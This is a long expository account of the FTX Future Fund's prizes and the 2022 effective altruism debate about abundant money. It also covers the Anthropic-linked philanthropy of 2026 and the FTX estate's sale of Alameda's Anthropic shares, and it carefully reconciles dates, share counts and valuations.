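A grantmaker has to predict whether an applicant will succeed, while the sponsor of a prize can wait for the results. If nobody succeeds, the sponsor keeps most of the money, as the sponsor of the Inverse Scaling Prize did with almost four-fifths of the pool. Prizes also make it easier to reward strangers. One winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize gave only the name The Floating Droid. The organizers could test his questions without knowing anything about him, but no sensible funder would have given an anonymous applicant a large grant in advance.

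The entrants bear the financial risk instead. Open Philanthropy's $225,000 in prizes came to about $1,700 for each of its 135 entries. At Kwa's rate of pay, that would cover less than three days' work, and a serious essay on AGI takes much longer. People with savings or a secure job can take that risk more easily than a student who has to pay rent.

Gabriel Recchia received both kinds of support. He won $5,000 in the Inverse Scaling Prize for showing that some large models confuse significant figures with decimal places. Through the open call, the fund had also promised him $380,000 to study whether language models could help people spot bad arguments. He could build the set of rounding questions cheaply and submit it for judging afterwards. The larger study needed staff, computing power and human participants, which he could hardly have paid for himself in the hope of winning a prize.

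Prizes therefore suit work that is quick to attempt and easy to check. The Inverse Scaling Prize met both conditions, and its two rounds reduced the risk further by letting entrants improve their work after receiving feedback. The Worldview Prize met neither condition, because a good essay could take months and nobody could check a forecast about 2043 in time to award the money. The fund would have had to pay for essays that persuaded it, whether or not they were right.

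## The argument over whether abundant money distorted incentives

When the fund launched the Worldview Prize, which offered to pay people who changed its beliefs, people in effective altruism had been arguing since the spring of 2022 about whether the fund's money was changing their own. They feared that easy money would attract dishonest people, bias honest people's judgment, raise costs and make the movement look self-serving. Most of their evidence was anecdotal, and the best-known posts focused much more on the people receiving the money than on Sam Bankman-Fried, who provided it. The argument resumed in late 2025, when Anthropic employees were preparing to give away far more than the Future Fund had.

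### The posts of spring and summer 2022

Nathan Young started one of the first long discussions in late March with a Forum post called *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022). In the first week of April, a newcomer using the name CitizenTen warned in *The Vultures Are Circling* (2022) that people were learning to fake an interest in good causes to get grants. On 12 April, George Rosenfeld worried in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022) about how the spending looked and how it affected people's thinking.

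In May 2022, Will MacAskill published the main reply, *EA and the current funding situation*. He accepted many of the worries but thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little with its money. Ben Kuhn answered that MacAskill and Rosenfeld had both missed the biggest danger, grift. That summer, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit listed ways money can make things worse and asked grantmakers to count these harms against a grant.

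None of these writers wanted the money to stop. Rosenfeld called the spending "probably a very good thing overall", and Kuhn also thought more funding was good on balance.

MacAskill wrote in a personal capacity, but he was on the Future Fund's team and thanked three of his colleagues there for comments on the post. He explained why the team felt pressure to spend. He put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion and Gary Wang's at $5.9 billion. At a 5 percent return, those fortunes would grow by about $1.5 billion a year. If the fund gave away $300 million in 2022, as he supposed it might, they would still grow by about $1.2 billion.

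### People who came for the money

CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants. The Atlas Fellowship, which the Future Fund supported, was offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions. People online were telling each other that they only had to pretend to care, and CitizenTen had heard of chat groups for gaming the applications.

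When readers asked for proof, CitizenTen admitted that the evidence was all hearsay and anecdote and that such behavior was not yet common. CitizenTen had already written in the post that sincere applicants far outnumbered insincere ones.

Kuhn argued that a few grifters could do great damage. If they only wasted half the money, the movement would do half as much good, which is tolerable when the best projects are many times better than the rest. But in his view, people who care only about money and power are better at getting them than people who also care about the work. They prefer colleagues who will not expose them, and they control what their superiors hear. Honest people find this unpleasant and leave. Without countermeasures, Kuhn expected the share of grift to end up closer to 100 percent than to 50.

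He based this theory on large companies. At one firm, several senior people signed a memo opposing the promotion of a manager whom almost everyone considered incompetent, and the firm promoted him in the next round anyway. The theory fits the Future Fund poorly, because the fund's small staff dealt directly with hundreds of separate grantees, and a dishonest grantee could not easily suppress bad news about the others. It fits better inside a grantee that grows quickly and adds layers of management, as the fund hoped its massively scalable projects would.

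One of Kuhn's readers replied that grifters would fail to show results and so would not get a second grant. Another asked for examples of AI safety organizations that had lost funding for lack of results. A respondent named one and said the others were not public. This was weak evidence for a safeguard the fund relied on heavily, especially in a field where a sincere researcher may also have little to show after several years.

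Kuhn's best evidence was that someone who had received substantial money from one or more very large EA donors admitted to him that the case for the project was tenuous, judged by the donors' own priorities. Kuhn still expected the work to do a lot of good if it succeeded. The donors had apparently been easy to persuade, but the applicant was not a swindler.

In September, Klee (2022) complained in *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down* that joining the movement had become a great way to get a large pot of money. On his newsletter, a reader defended some applicants whose projects Klee had listed as grifts. Two of them had answered strangers' objections at length on Manifold, the prediction site, and seemed to regard their projects as their life's work. This suggests they were sincere, though their projects could still have been bad.

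One commenter on Kuhn's post suggested paying people so little that grifters would not bother to apply. The commenter's model was CEEALAR, a hostel for effective altruists in Blackpool, England, which accepted many of its applicants but gave them only vegan food, a room and a very small income. Living together also made it harder for anyone to keep up a pretense. But such terms would have put off most people with children or a good job, including many experienced engineers whom AI safety needed.

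### Pressure on what people believed

Money can also influence people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a free book about effective altruism and learns she can be paid to run a longtermist group and flown to conferences. She would have little reason to look for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had met several organizers who were not convinced of longtermism but worked on it because the funding was there.

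Kulveit gave the example of an assistant professor in AI who wants money for doctoral students and hears that there is plenty for AI safety. He writes a proposal explaining why the work his group would have done anyway also helps with alignment. By the time he finishes, he believes it, and he then convinces some of his students. No one has lied, but the funder has paid for ordinary AI research, and the students now have a mistaken idea of what alignment needs.

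The example was invented, but the fund's staff saw something similar in the open call, where many applicants seemed to have forced existing projects to fit the areas of interest. A commenter on Kulveit's post thought funders could follow up on grants to check that the work had helped safety more than capabilities. That would catch the clearest cases, but it would have taken a small team with no AI specialist a lot of time.

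Funders can distort a field even when each researcher is honest. In another of Kulveit's examples, a wealthy organization offers a large reward for work on an alignment agenda it likes. Researchers who had chosen their topics on the advice of senior colleagues switch to the sponsor's agenda, and the world becomes less safe because the sponsor has worse taste than those colleagues. An assistant professor of AI at Cambridge similarly complained on the Forum that EA money drew people away from neighboring subjects such as AI ethics and the safety of systems already in wide use.

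Bankman-Fried's political spending gave one of Kulveit's readers a real case to consider. The reader had long thought that the movement neglected politics, but was troubled to see it take up the subject only after Bankman-Fried put about $12 million behind Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon. As far as the reader knew, Bankman-Fried had no expertise in political science and had offered no new analysis. Funding makes an idea more feasible, so it is reasonable to give the idea more attention. But the money did not make politics any more likely to be a good way to reduce risk, and the reader suspected that people were treating it as if it did.

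MacAskill thought deferring too much to people with a reputation for cleverness was probably a bigger threat to good thinking than money was. He also pointed to the regranting program as a partial remedy, though the fund's veto over regrants limited how much it could help.

### Expenses, salaries and the habit of comparing costs

Rosenfeld remembered effective altruist meetings where members felt uneasy about eating in expensive restaurants because of what the money could do for a charity. By 2022, the movement was paying for weekly restaurant dinners to keep students interested. He estimated that a good global health charity could save a life with about $5,000, so spending that much on a speculative longtermist project meant one more death in the short term. He suggested choosing cheaper hotels, booking flights earlier and publishing estimates of what student programs achieved for their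 cost.

MacAskill had been as frugal as anyone. In 2013, the Centre for Effective Altruism had about a dozen people working in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's office, where they ate the same baguettes and hummus every day. Starting salaries were £15,000 a year. MacAskill thought this was right at the time, but that staff hours had since become scarcer than money, so it now made sense to pay for anything that saved staff time.

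MacAskill supported the change with a calculation. If bringing one person to an introductory retreat costs $200, and the retreat has a 1 in 500,000 chance of inspiring that person to earn and donate $100 million, the expected donation is $200, enough to cover the cost. He thought the real chance was far higher.

By the same method, a 1 in 5,000 chance would justify spending $20,000 on each guest. MacAskill said that organizers should still prefer a cheaper retreat if it worked as well. But a method that can justify almost any expense barely helps them choose between a cheap hotel and a grand one. Such estimates also depended heavily on one donor. MacAskill calculated that the movement had raised over $30 billion for about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. Most of the $30 billion was the paper wealth of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. He thought the return would look very good even without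 FTX.

Plentiful money can also keep weak projects going. MacAskill cited No Lean Season as a model of good conduct. The charity closed and published its reasons after a randomized trial found less benefit than it had hoped. Kulveit thought large grants made such honesty harder. For example, a young person with a big grant to build a national EA group may realize after a few months that the plan is premature, but returning most of the money would feel like a public failure.

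Kulveit described a well-funded new project that hires an operations manager away from another EA organization at ten times the usual salary. The project thinks it has solved its problem, but the movement has no more managers than before. He also claimed that pay for the same work could differ more than tenfold between organizations. He did not name the organizations, so readers could not check whether such gaps were common.

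The Future Fund's listed grants to individual AI safety researchers do not show inflation on that scale, since they paid well below a typical Anthropic salary. AI companies influenced pay in technical AI safety more than charities did. A funder that offered only 2013 salaries would have saved some money but lost many of the people it wanted.

### The movement's reputation

Rosenfeld answered more objections to the movement's spending than to its ideas. People asked him why a charity should pay for his transatlantic flights, or send privileged students away for a weekend in a rented house. Some had heard about a program that brought effective altruists to the Bahamas, where FTX was based. The critics included committed members and a student who might otherwise have joined. Many also struggled to understand how the movement could have more money than it could spend well while people were still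 dying of malaria.

Several of his readers had seen the opposite reaction. The movement's reluctance to spend had put one of them off years earlier, because it suggested that members did not take their own cost-benefit arguments seriously. Another, who hired staff, said far more candidates asked why the salary was so low for such important work than why it was so high. After a free retreat, Harvard's EA group asked students how uncomfortable the spending had made them. The organizer admitted that everyone who answered had accepted the invitation, so the survey missed anyone who had stayed away in disgust.

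These accounts are compatible, since frugality appeals to some people and repels others. Frugality also gave strangers a reason to trust the movement. MacAskill pointed out that living on rice and beans is easier for people who really care than for those who are pretending. When he met someone who flew business class, he could not easily tell whether they were saving time for important work or enjoying themselves. He recommended avoiding luxuries that brought little benefit, especially on university campuses, and not joking about money.

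How expensive something looked was only loosely related to what it cost. MacAskill knew of an organization that received complaints about holding a conference at a very grand venue, but a charitable foundation owned the building and rented it out cheaply.

### Effort spent on winning grants

Large grants give everyone a reason to spend time pursuing them, including people with excellent projects. The Future Fund's open call committed about $27 million and drew some 1,700 applications, so the average application had an expected value of around $16,000. Someone who valued their time at $50 an hour could have spent 300 hours on an application with average prospects and still expected to gain. If all 1,700 applicants had done so, they would have spent about $25.5 million worth of time, nearly as much as the fund committed.

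The short form limited this waste, because a few paragraphs don't take 300 hours to write. But it also gave applicants a reason to put the effort into personal contacts instead. One reader of Kuhn's post, who wanted more attention for European Union policy, had heard a joke that a few weeks of socializing in Oxford would change more minds than the same time spent writing for the Forum. He hoped it was untrue, but feared that among ten honest effective altruists, the best self-promoter would gain the most influence.

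Another reader observed that scarcity can cause the same problem. If a technology company hires only the very best interview performers, it will hire many people who looked up the questions in advance. If it hires anyone who does well, honest candidates have less need to rehearse. On this view, the worst arrangement is a large prize that few people can win, which fairly describes the open call. Regrants of $10,000 or $20,000 to students gave people much less to compete for, although they also gave them a reason to befriend regrantors.

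### The cost of funding too little

MacAskill's main argument was that unfunded projects are easy to overlook. People criticize organizations that waste money, but hardly anyone is blamed for not founding one that should exist. For similar reasons, he distrusted the habit of dropping a plan whenever one person objected strongly. He used Beckstead's term for this, the bureaucrat's curse. It is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse because the most pessimistic person decides for everyone.

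He gave an example of why a funder should tolerate many failures. A funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 achieve nothing. Through the other grant, the funder finds a project that can use $100 million and do 20 percent more good per dollar than its next best option. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million.

The same reasoning applies to screening out grifters. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people each ask for $100,000 to work on AI safety, and 30 of them are insincere. A stricter process that rejects 20 of those 30 saves $2 million. If it also rejects one researcher with an odd background whose work would have been worth $10 million, the funder ends up about $8 million worse off. CitizenTen had reached a similar conclusion, and warned against responding to the "vultures" by tightening standards, testing applicants' loyalty to the movement's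 views or refusing to fund the young.

The strength of this argument for AI safety depends on three assumptions. First, somebody has to recognize the successful grant, or the funder will never put the $100 million into it. Second, the best work has to be much more valuable than the typical project, which is plausible but hard to establish in a field with so few agreed successes. Third, the failures have to be harmless. In MacAskill's example, the net gain would disappear if one of the 99 failures did $10 million worth of damage, perhaps by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. He recognized that a charitable project can do almost unlimited harm, but thought the movement was handling that risk fairly well and was usually too cautious.

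The argument is a good reason to fund unfamiliar people, but it doesn't excuse neglecting safeguards that would turn hardly anyone away. The fund could have published every grant, asked grantees a year later what they had done, and reviewed requests for a second grant more closely, without rejecting any promising researcher who applied for a first grant.

### What the fund did about it

Beckstead's May post on the fund's vetting was partly a reply to people who thought anyone who asked could get money. MacAskill also stressed that the open call had accepted few applications, but a high rejection rate cannot show whether the successful applicants were sincere.

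Regrantors also put up $100,000 for an essay contest on criticisms of effective altruism. Rosenfeld was already calling the funding of criticism "a great start" on 12 April, so the contest was not simply a response to the debate. He doubted that such funding would be enough. People who had accepted travel money might still feel expected to agree with the funder, and he noted that they would find it harder to publish a post like his. The contest helped by giving critics a reason to speak, but they were competing for money from the donors whose influence worried them. The prize money was also less than 0.1% of what the fund had committed by mid-June, and the fund promised nine times the prize money for blogs about effective altruism and longtermism.

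The fund did not slow down much. Klee's appeal appeared on 30 September, a week after the fund offered up to $1.5 million for an essay.

### Suspicion of grantees and trust in the donor

Almost all of these worries concerned people who received money or hoped to. Participants debated how to detect insincere applicants, overpaid staff and students who joined for the free travel. One of Rosenfeld's commenters wanted the movement to refuse to hire or fund people of bad character, however useful they seemed. Another recalled that the startup investor Y Combinator used to have a rule against accepting unpleasant founders, but neither commenter proposed a similar rule for accepting donations.

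MacAskill treated the donor's reliability as a question of how long the money would last and did not ask where it came from. He warned that cryptocurrency fortunes are volatile and that the movement's funds could shrink a great deal, "especially if FTX crashes". He also praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla, as examples of visible commitment that wins people's trust. By MacAskill's own account, such signals are convincing only when they are hard to fake. A billionaire can easily choose to drive a cheap car, so the Corolla was much weaker evidence of good character than a low salary was for a young charity worker.

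In a reply to MacAskill, one writer quoted an internal memo to argue that abundant money would reward people for deceiving others and attract those who were comfortable doing so. This argument came closer to what later went wrong, but it mainly concerned people trying to get hold of the movement's resources. The greatest damage to the movement's reputation came from a donor's fraud, which stricter treatment of grantees would not have prevented.

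### The argument returns with Anthropic's money

FTX's collapse ended the debate before it was settled, because the movement suddenly had too little money rather than too much. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a Forum post from December 2025, reopened it at a time when many people at AI companies knew about effective altruism and planned to donate, and Anthropic's employees would probably soon be able to sell shares. The post revisited CitizenTen's warning and said the movement had only begun to face the question when FTX collapsed.

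Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at about $37.8 billion. When Anthropic went public in November, they were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to an Associated Press report on the Utah news site KSL. The pledges are not legally binding. The following week, Dagens PS's Swedish report *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* noted that the co-founders could withdraw them and that the shares had already fallen below the offering price.

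Anthropic itself has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which might support charities or give money directly to groups of people, for example to help with AI's effects on employment. According to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and may not spend its shares on politics or lobbying. It can receive another 2 percent of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half, if the board agrees.

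Anthropic also matches its employees' donations of shares. About half of them take part, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays estimates by the technology site TechCrunch, which make up all but the first row here:

| Commitment | Approximate value | Who decides where it goes |
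|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80 percent pledges | $112 billion | Each co-founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion | Each employee |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $53 billion | Follows the employees' gifts |

Adding the rows together would give an unreliable total because they use different share prices. The first uses the offering price of $83, while the estimate for the Public Benefit Fund uses about $95. The co-founders' pledges may also overlap with the employees'. Anthropic matches each share donated by longer-serving employees with three shares, and each share donated by newer staff with one. If those are the only two rates, employees who qualify for the higher one must have pledged about $15 billion of the $23 billion.

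Even the $23 billion is more than 100 times what the Future Fund had promised by September 2022. Not all of it will reach charities soon. KSL reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, and some will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which can hold the money for years before giving it to charities.

Commentators disagreed about how closely this resembled 2022. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* stressed that the new wealth came from companies with real revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who had taken part in the 2022 discussion of regrantors, told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of honestly earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. Having to return money was one of the worst problems FTX's grantees faced.

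Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. Thousands of employees deciding for themselves should be harder to persuade with one well-designed proposal than four or five people at the Future Fund. But until the employees sell their shares, their donations all depend on one company's share price, much as the FTX Foundation's four donors all depended on FTX.

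The fear of insincere applicants also returned. *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* (2026) objected to publicizing a forecast that $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropy might soon arrive, because the publicity could attract the wrong people. Another Forum member disliked calling people vultures for seeking funding, but shared the alarm about the movement's culture and wanted donors to invest heavily in grantmaking so that somebody would examine the proposals properly.

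Others worried about their own motives. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) describes its author being drawn to certain jobs only because they offered more money or closeness to power, and calls this "a corruption of my spirit". According to Fore (2026) in Fortune, Anthropic's leaders worried that AI workers were putting money before the company's mission, and had reportedly begun to raise the subject in interviews with job candidates.

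The 2026 debate paid much more attention to the donors' interests. Bankman-Fried made most of his money from cryptocurrency, so few AI safety grantees had professional reasons to criticize his main business. Many potential recipients of Anthropic money study, test or campaign about the kind of systems Anthropic sells. Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, quoted a Forum user who expected donors from the industry to be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation is hard to test, since a funder could also reject the group because of disagreements over strategy.

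The conflict is clearest for outside bodies that check AI companies' safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might do this work. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit could meet that condition by owning no shares but still depend on donors whose wealth would fall if it published a damaging review.

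## Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic and the sale of the shares

Sam Bankman-Fried made his largest bet on AI through his trading firm, Alameda Research, rather than the Future Fund. In 2021, before the fund existed, Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic, the company that later released the AI model Claude, and received about 44.5 million shares. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. At Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price, they would have been worth about $37 billion.

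The investment was more than twice what the Future Fund had promised to all its causes by September 2022, and about 16 times the estimated $32 million the fund gave to AI safety. Most of the money Bankman-Fried directed toward AI therefore went to a company building advanced AI systems.

### The deal

Some accounts date the investment to 2021 and others to 2022. In court papers, FTX's bankruptcy team put it in 2021, and The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* specifies October. But a timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026) says Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, in a round led by Bankman-Fried. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, he spent the money in late 2021 and Anthropic announced the investment the following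 April. The earlier date therefore seems to be that of the purchase, and the later one that of the announcement.

Alameda's $500 million made up about 86 percent of the round, so the other investors together put in about $80 million. Alameda bought 44.54 million shares, which works out to about $11.23 a share. The stake was 13.56 percent of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion for Anthropic.

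Journalists disagree about whose money paid for the Anthropic investment. Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*, relaying Financial Times reporting, names Alameda as the buyer and Bankman-Fried as its 90 percent owner. Others write that FTX paid. Both versions are partly right, because Alameda had been taking money that customers had deposited at FTX, and Bankman-Fried used it for investments such as Anthropic.

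### No vote and no board seat

Bankman-Fried got very little influence over Anthropic for an investor who owned more than an eighth of a young company. In *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Amodei said there had been enough "red flags" about Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him shares without voting rights. Amodei added that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than he had ever imagined.

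Amodei said this well after Bankman-Fried's conviction, when anyone who had done business with him had good reason to say they had been wary. His account of the motive is therefore weaker evidence than the terms of the sale, which are hard to misrepresent afterwards. Founders also have other reasons to sell non-voting shares, such as keeping control of their company. Still, the terms protected Anthropic against its biggest investor. The Future Fund's grantees could not protect themselves this way, because a charity has no shares and could only accept or refuse Bankman-Fried's money.

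### What each side wanted

Bankman-Fried and Amodei both say that AI safety brought them together. Amodei had left OpenAI in late 2020 after disagreements over how to make AI safer, and mutual acquaintances introduced them soon afterwards. In a phone interview from prison in 2026, Bankman-Fried said he and his colleagues had wanted AI companies to be responsible, and that Anthropic "seemed far more committed to that than the other major companies". Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried was optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety, and therefore a good fit.

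Bankman-Fried has an obvious interest in presenting his use of customers' money as public-spirited, but his concern about AI predates his defense. The Future Fund made AI a main cause within months of the investment. Other effective altruists had also backed Anthropic, including Jaan Tallinn, who led its $124 million first funding round in May 2021.

Profit was as good a reason as safety to buy the shares. Amodei told prospective investors that his team could build leading AI models at a tenth of the usual cost. Anyone who believed him and expected AI to transform the economy would have wanted a stake, whether or not they cared about safety. Since either motive could explain the purchase, it isn't evidence of which was stronger.

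According to Kantrowitz, Anthropic's early plan was to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure other companies to follow, and publish most of what it learned apart from the core technical details. Funding this plan could improve safety if rivals copied the practices because customers, employees or governments came to expect them. It could also backfire, since another strong competitor gives every company more reason to hurry. A grantmaker judging the plan as a charitable project would have had to decide which effect was larger.

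The money probably mattered a great deal to Anthropic, since it was about 70 percent of everything the company had raised by April 2022. Investors began competing to put billions into AI companies only after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic might have raised a similar amount from others in 2021, but it would probably have had to accept a lower price or wait.

### The first attempt to sell

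When FTX failed, Bankman-Fried handed control to John J. Ray III, who had managed the winding up of the energy company Enron. Ray's job was to sell FTX's assets, which included obscure digital coins, property in the Bahamas and shares in other companies, to raise money for its customers and other creditors.

In June 2023, Semafor reported that the estate's bankers at Perella Weinberg were quietly offering the Anthropic shares to investors. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $4.6 billion. The estate's stake had shrunk from 13.56 percent but was at least the 7.84 percent it held the following year, so it was worth between $360 million and $620 million at that valuation. Selling at that price would have brought in roughly what Alameda had paid.

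The bankers were discussing whether to sell all the shares or keep some in case AI valuations kept rising. A recent sale gave them reason to hesitate. In March 2023, the estate had received $96 million for its rights to buy 800 million units of a little-known digital coin. The coin began trading two months later, and by the time of Semafor's report, those rights would have been worth $730 million.

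Semafor's two reporters on the story wrote that bankruptcy managers have to get as much as they can for a failed company's assets, but soon enough to help its creditors. They said that betting on a startup's future price is a job for venture capitalists and that Anthropic might still lose to much larger rivals, but that an early sale could prove to be "one of the great missed opportunities of all time".

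The estate did not sell the shares that summer, and it benefited from waiting. In September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and in October, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion.

### The customers' objection and the court's approval

In early February 2024, the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell its 7.84 percent stake in Anthropic, either at auction or through private sales. It wanted a quick decision, with objections due by 15 February and a hearing on 22 February. Its lawyers redacted the price they hoped to get, because bidders who knew it would have had less reason to offer more.

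In a motion quoted in Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, the estate asked for the flexibility to sell its shares "at different times, and by different means". It planned to fit the sales around Anthropic's own fundraising.

A group of customers objected that their deposits had paid for the shares. This mattered because a bankruptcy estate can normally distribute only what belonged to the failed company. If a thief buys a painting with stolen cash, the victim may be able to claim the painting itself, including any increase in its value, instead of seeking repayment alongside the thief's other creditors. If the court had accepted a similar claim to the Anthropic shares, the customers could have argued that the shares, or the money from selling them, should go directly to them.

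Such a claim is hard to prove when thousands of people's money has passed through the same accounts. It also raises the question of which customers' money bought the Anthropic shares rather than, say, property in the Bahamas. The customers and the estate reached a compromise before the hearing, and Judge John Dorsey then approved the sale, according to a news summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI).

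### The two sales

The estate sold the shares in two batches. The first was about 29.5 million shares for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported that the estate filed papers for this sale on 22 March 2024 and set a 1 April deadline for objections. The remaining 15 million or so shares brought in about $452 million in May and June, for a total of roughly $1.34 billion.

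Both batches sold for about $30 a share, 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. That price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* noted that, when the judge approved the sale, press reports had put the company's value at either $18 billion or $15 billion. The estate's price looks fair for the time, since it fell between those two figures and a large block of shares in a private company is usually difficult to sell without a discount.

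The buyers included the Ford Foundation, the investment firm G Squared, funds managed by Fidelity, and an investment vehicle linked to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment companies. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, also bought shares. Together, the buyers paid $1.34 billion. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) attributes that whole amount to Jane Street, but it also names several of the other buyers, so Jane Street must have bought only part of the stake.

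Anthropic kept the $500 million. It had given shares in exchange, and the estate sold them for much more than FTX had paid. This is why the collapse hurt Anthropic much less than the Future Fund's grantees. A nonprofit that had spent its grant on salaries had given FTX nothing the estate could sell, so the estate could recover the money only by asking for it back.

### How the stake shrank while its value grew

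Alameda's stake in Anthropic fell from 13.56 percent to 7.84 percent through dilution, even though Alameda still held all 44.5 million of its shares. When a company raises money, it usually creates new shares and sells them to investors, and it also creates shares to pay its employees. Each existing share then represents a smaller fraction of the company.

If 44.5 million shares were 13.56 percent of Anthropic, the company had about 328 million shares in total. If the same shares were later 7.84 percent, the total had grown to about 568 million, an increase of around 240 million.

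On 17 September 2026, Anthropic split each share into ten. The split did not change any shareholder's percentage or wealth, but it turned the former Alameda stake into 445.4 million shares. The table uses post-split shares throughout, so Alameda's purchase price appears as $1.12 per share instead of $11.23. The total share counts are calculated from the reported percentages and, for 2026, from Anthropic's valuation.

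| | Price per share | Total shares in Anthropic | Stake | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda's purchase, 2021 | $1.12 | about 3.3 billion | 13.56% | $500 million |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3.00 | about 5.7 billion | 7.84% | $1.34 billion |
| Public offering, 2026 | $83.00 | about 18 billion | about 2.5% | $37 billion |

Between the purchase and the public offering, Anthropic's total value rose about 400-fold. Dilution reduced the stake to less than a fifth of its original percentage, so the stake's value rose only about 74-fold. The new shares paid for the computers and staff that made the company more valuable. Without that money, Anthropic might have been worth very little, so the dilution was not simply a loss for shareholders.

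### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic set its offering price at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the range of $70 to $78 it had proposed earlier that month. At that price, 445.4 million shares would be worth just under $37 billion.

News reports give several other values for the stake, nearly all calculated by multiplying the same number of shares by a different price. HeadTopics' figure of $35 billion is consistent with the top of the proposed price range. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest Ever* gives roughly $37 billion, based on the offering price. Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian report, cites a figure of $43.3 billion, based on the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November.

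Minfin is wrong to warn that this figure ignores the dilution of the stake by later funding rounds. New shares reduce the percentage that an existing shareholder owns but not the number of shares they hold, and the market price already reflects how many shares exist. Minfin also warns, correctly, that the estate might have faced taxes or limits on when it could sell, and that trying to sell 445 million shares at once would probably have pushed the price down.

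The price moved a great deal in the first two weeks. It fell below $83 for the first time on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, when the shares the estate had sold for $1.34 billion would have been worth $32.9 billion. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a record of $122.18 during trading on 3 December. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* gives that day's closing price as $121.04, at which the same shares would have been worth about $53.9 billion.

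### Did the estate sell too early?

With hindsight, the estate clearly sold its Anthropic shares too early. It received $3 a share, adjusted for the split, and two and a half years later investors were paying $83. Some customers had wanted it to wait. Sunil Kavuri, who lost money at FTX and testified at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, said he had foreseen that the stake would become one of the estate's most valuable assets.

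It is harder to say that the estate made a bad decision with what it knew in 2024. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) lists the price per share in Anthropic's later funding rounds, adjusted for the split. Those prices show what the estate's 445.4 million shares would have been worth if it had kept them all:

| Date | Price per share | Value of the old stake |
|---|---|---|
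| Sales by the estate, spring 2024 | $3.00 | $1.3 billion |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $2.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $6.3 billion |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $11.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $26.2 billion |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $83.00 | $37.0 billion |

If the estate had waited another year and sold in March 2025, it would have nearly doubled its money. Customers would probably have praised the decision, but the estate would still have missed more than 90 percent of the shares' value at the offering. The shares gained more than two-thirds of that value after February 2026. To capture it, the estate would have had to repeatedly turn down excellent prices while holding money for people who had already waited more than three years.

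FTX's customers had not chosen to invest in Anthropic. Many had thought they were keeping cash or coins at an exchange and could withdraw them whenever they wanted, and some needed the money. If the estate had kept the shares and Anthropic had failed or been overtaken by a rival, the estate would have gambled with customers' property again, this time under a court's supervision.

In October 2024, the court approved the estate's plan to distribute between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, of which the Anthropic sales provided 8 or 9 percent. FTX estimated that most customers would receive at least 118 percent of what it owed them. By March 2026, most customers had received all or nearly all of what they were due under the plan.

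The 118 percent repayment is less generous than it sounds, because the plan valued each customer's account in dollars on the day FTX went bankrupt, when cryptocurrency prices were low. A customer who had held Bitcoin got its dollar value from November 2022 plus 18 percent, and missed the later rises in the price of Bitcoin and the value of the Anthropic shares. These customers had reason to object both to the dollar valuation and to the estate's sale of the shares.

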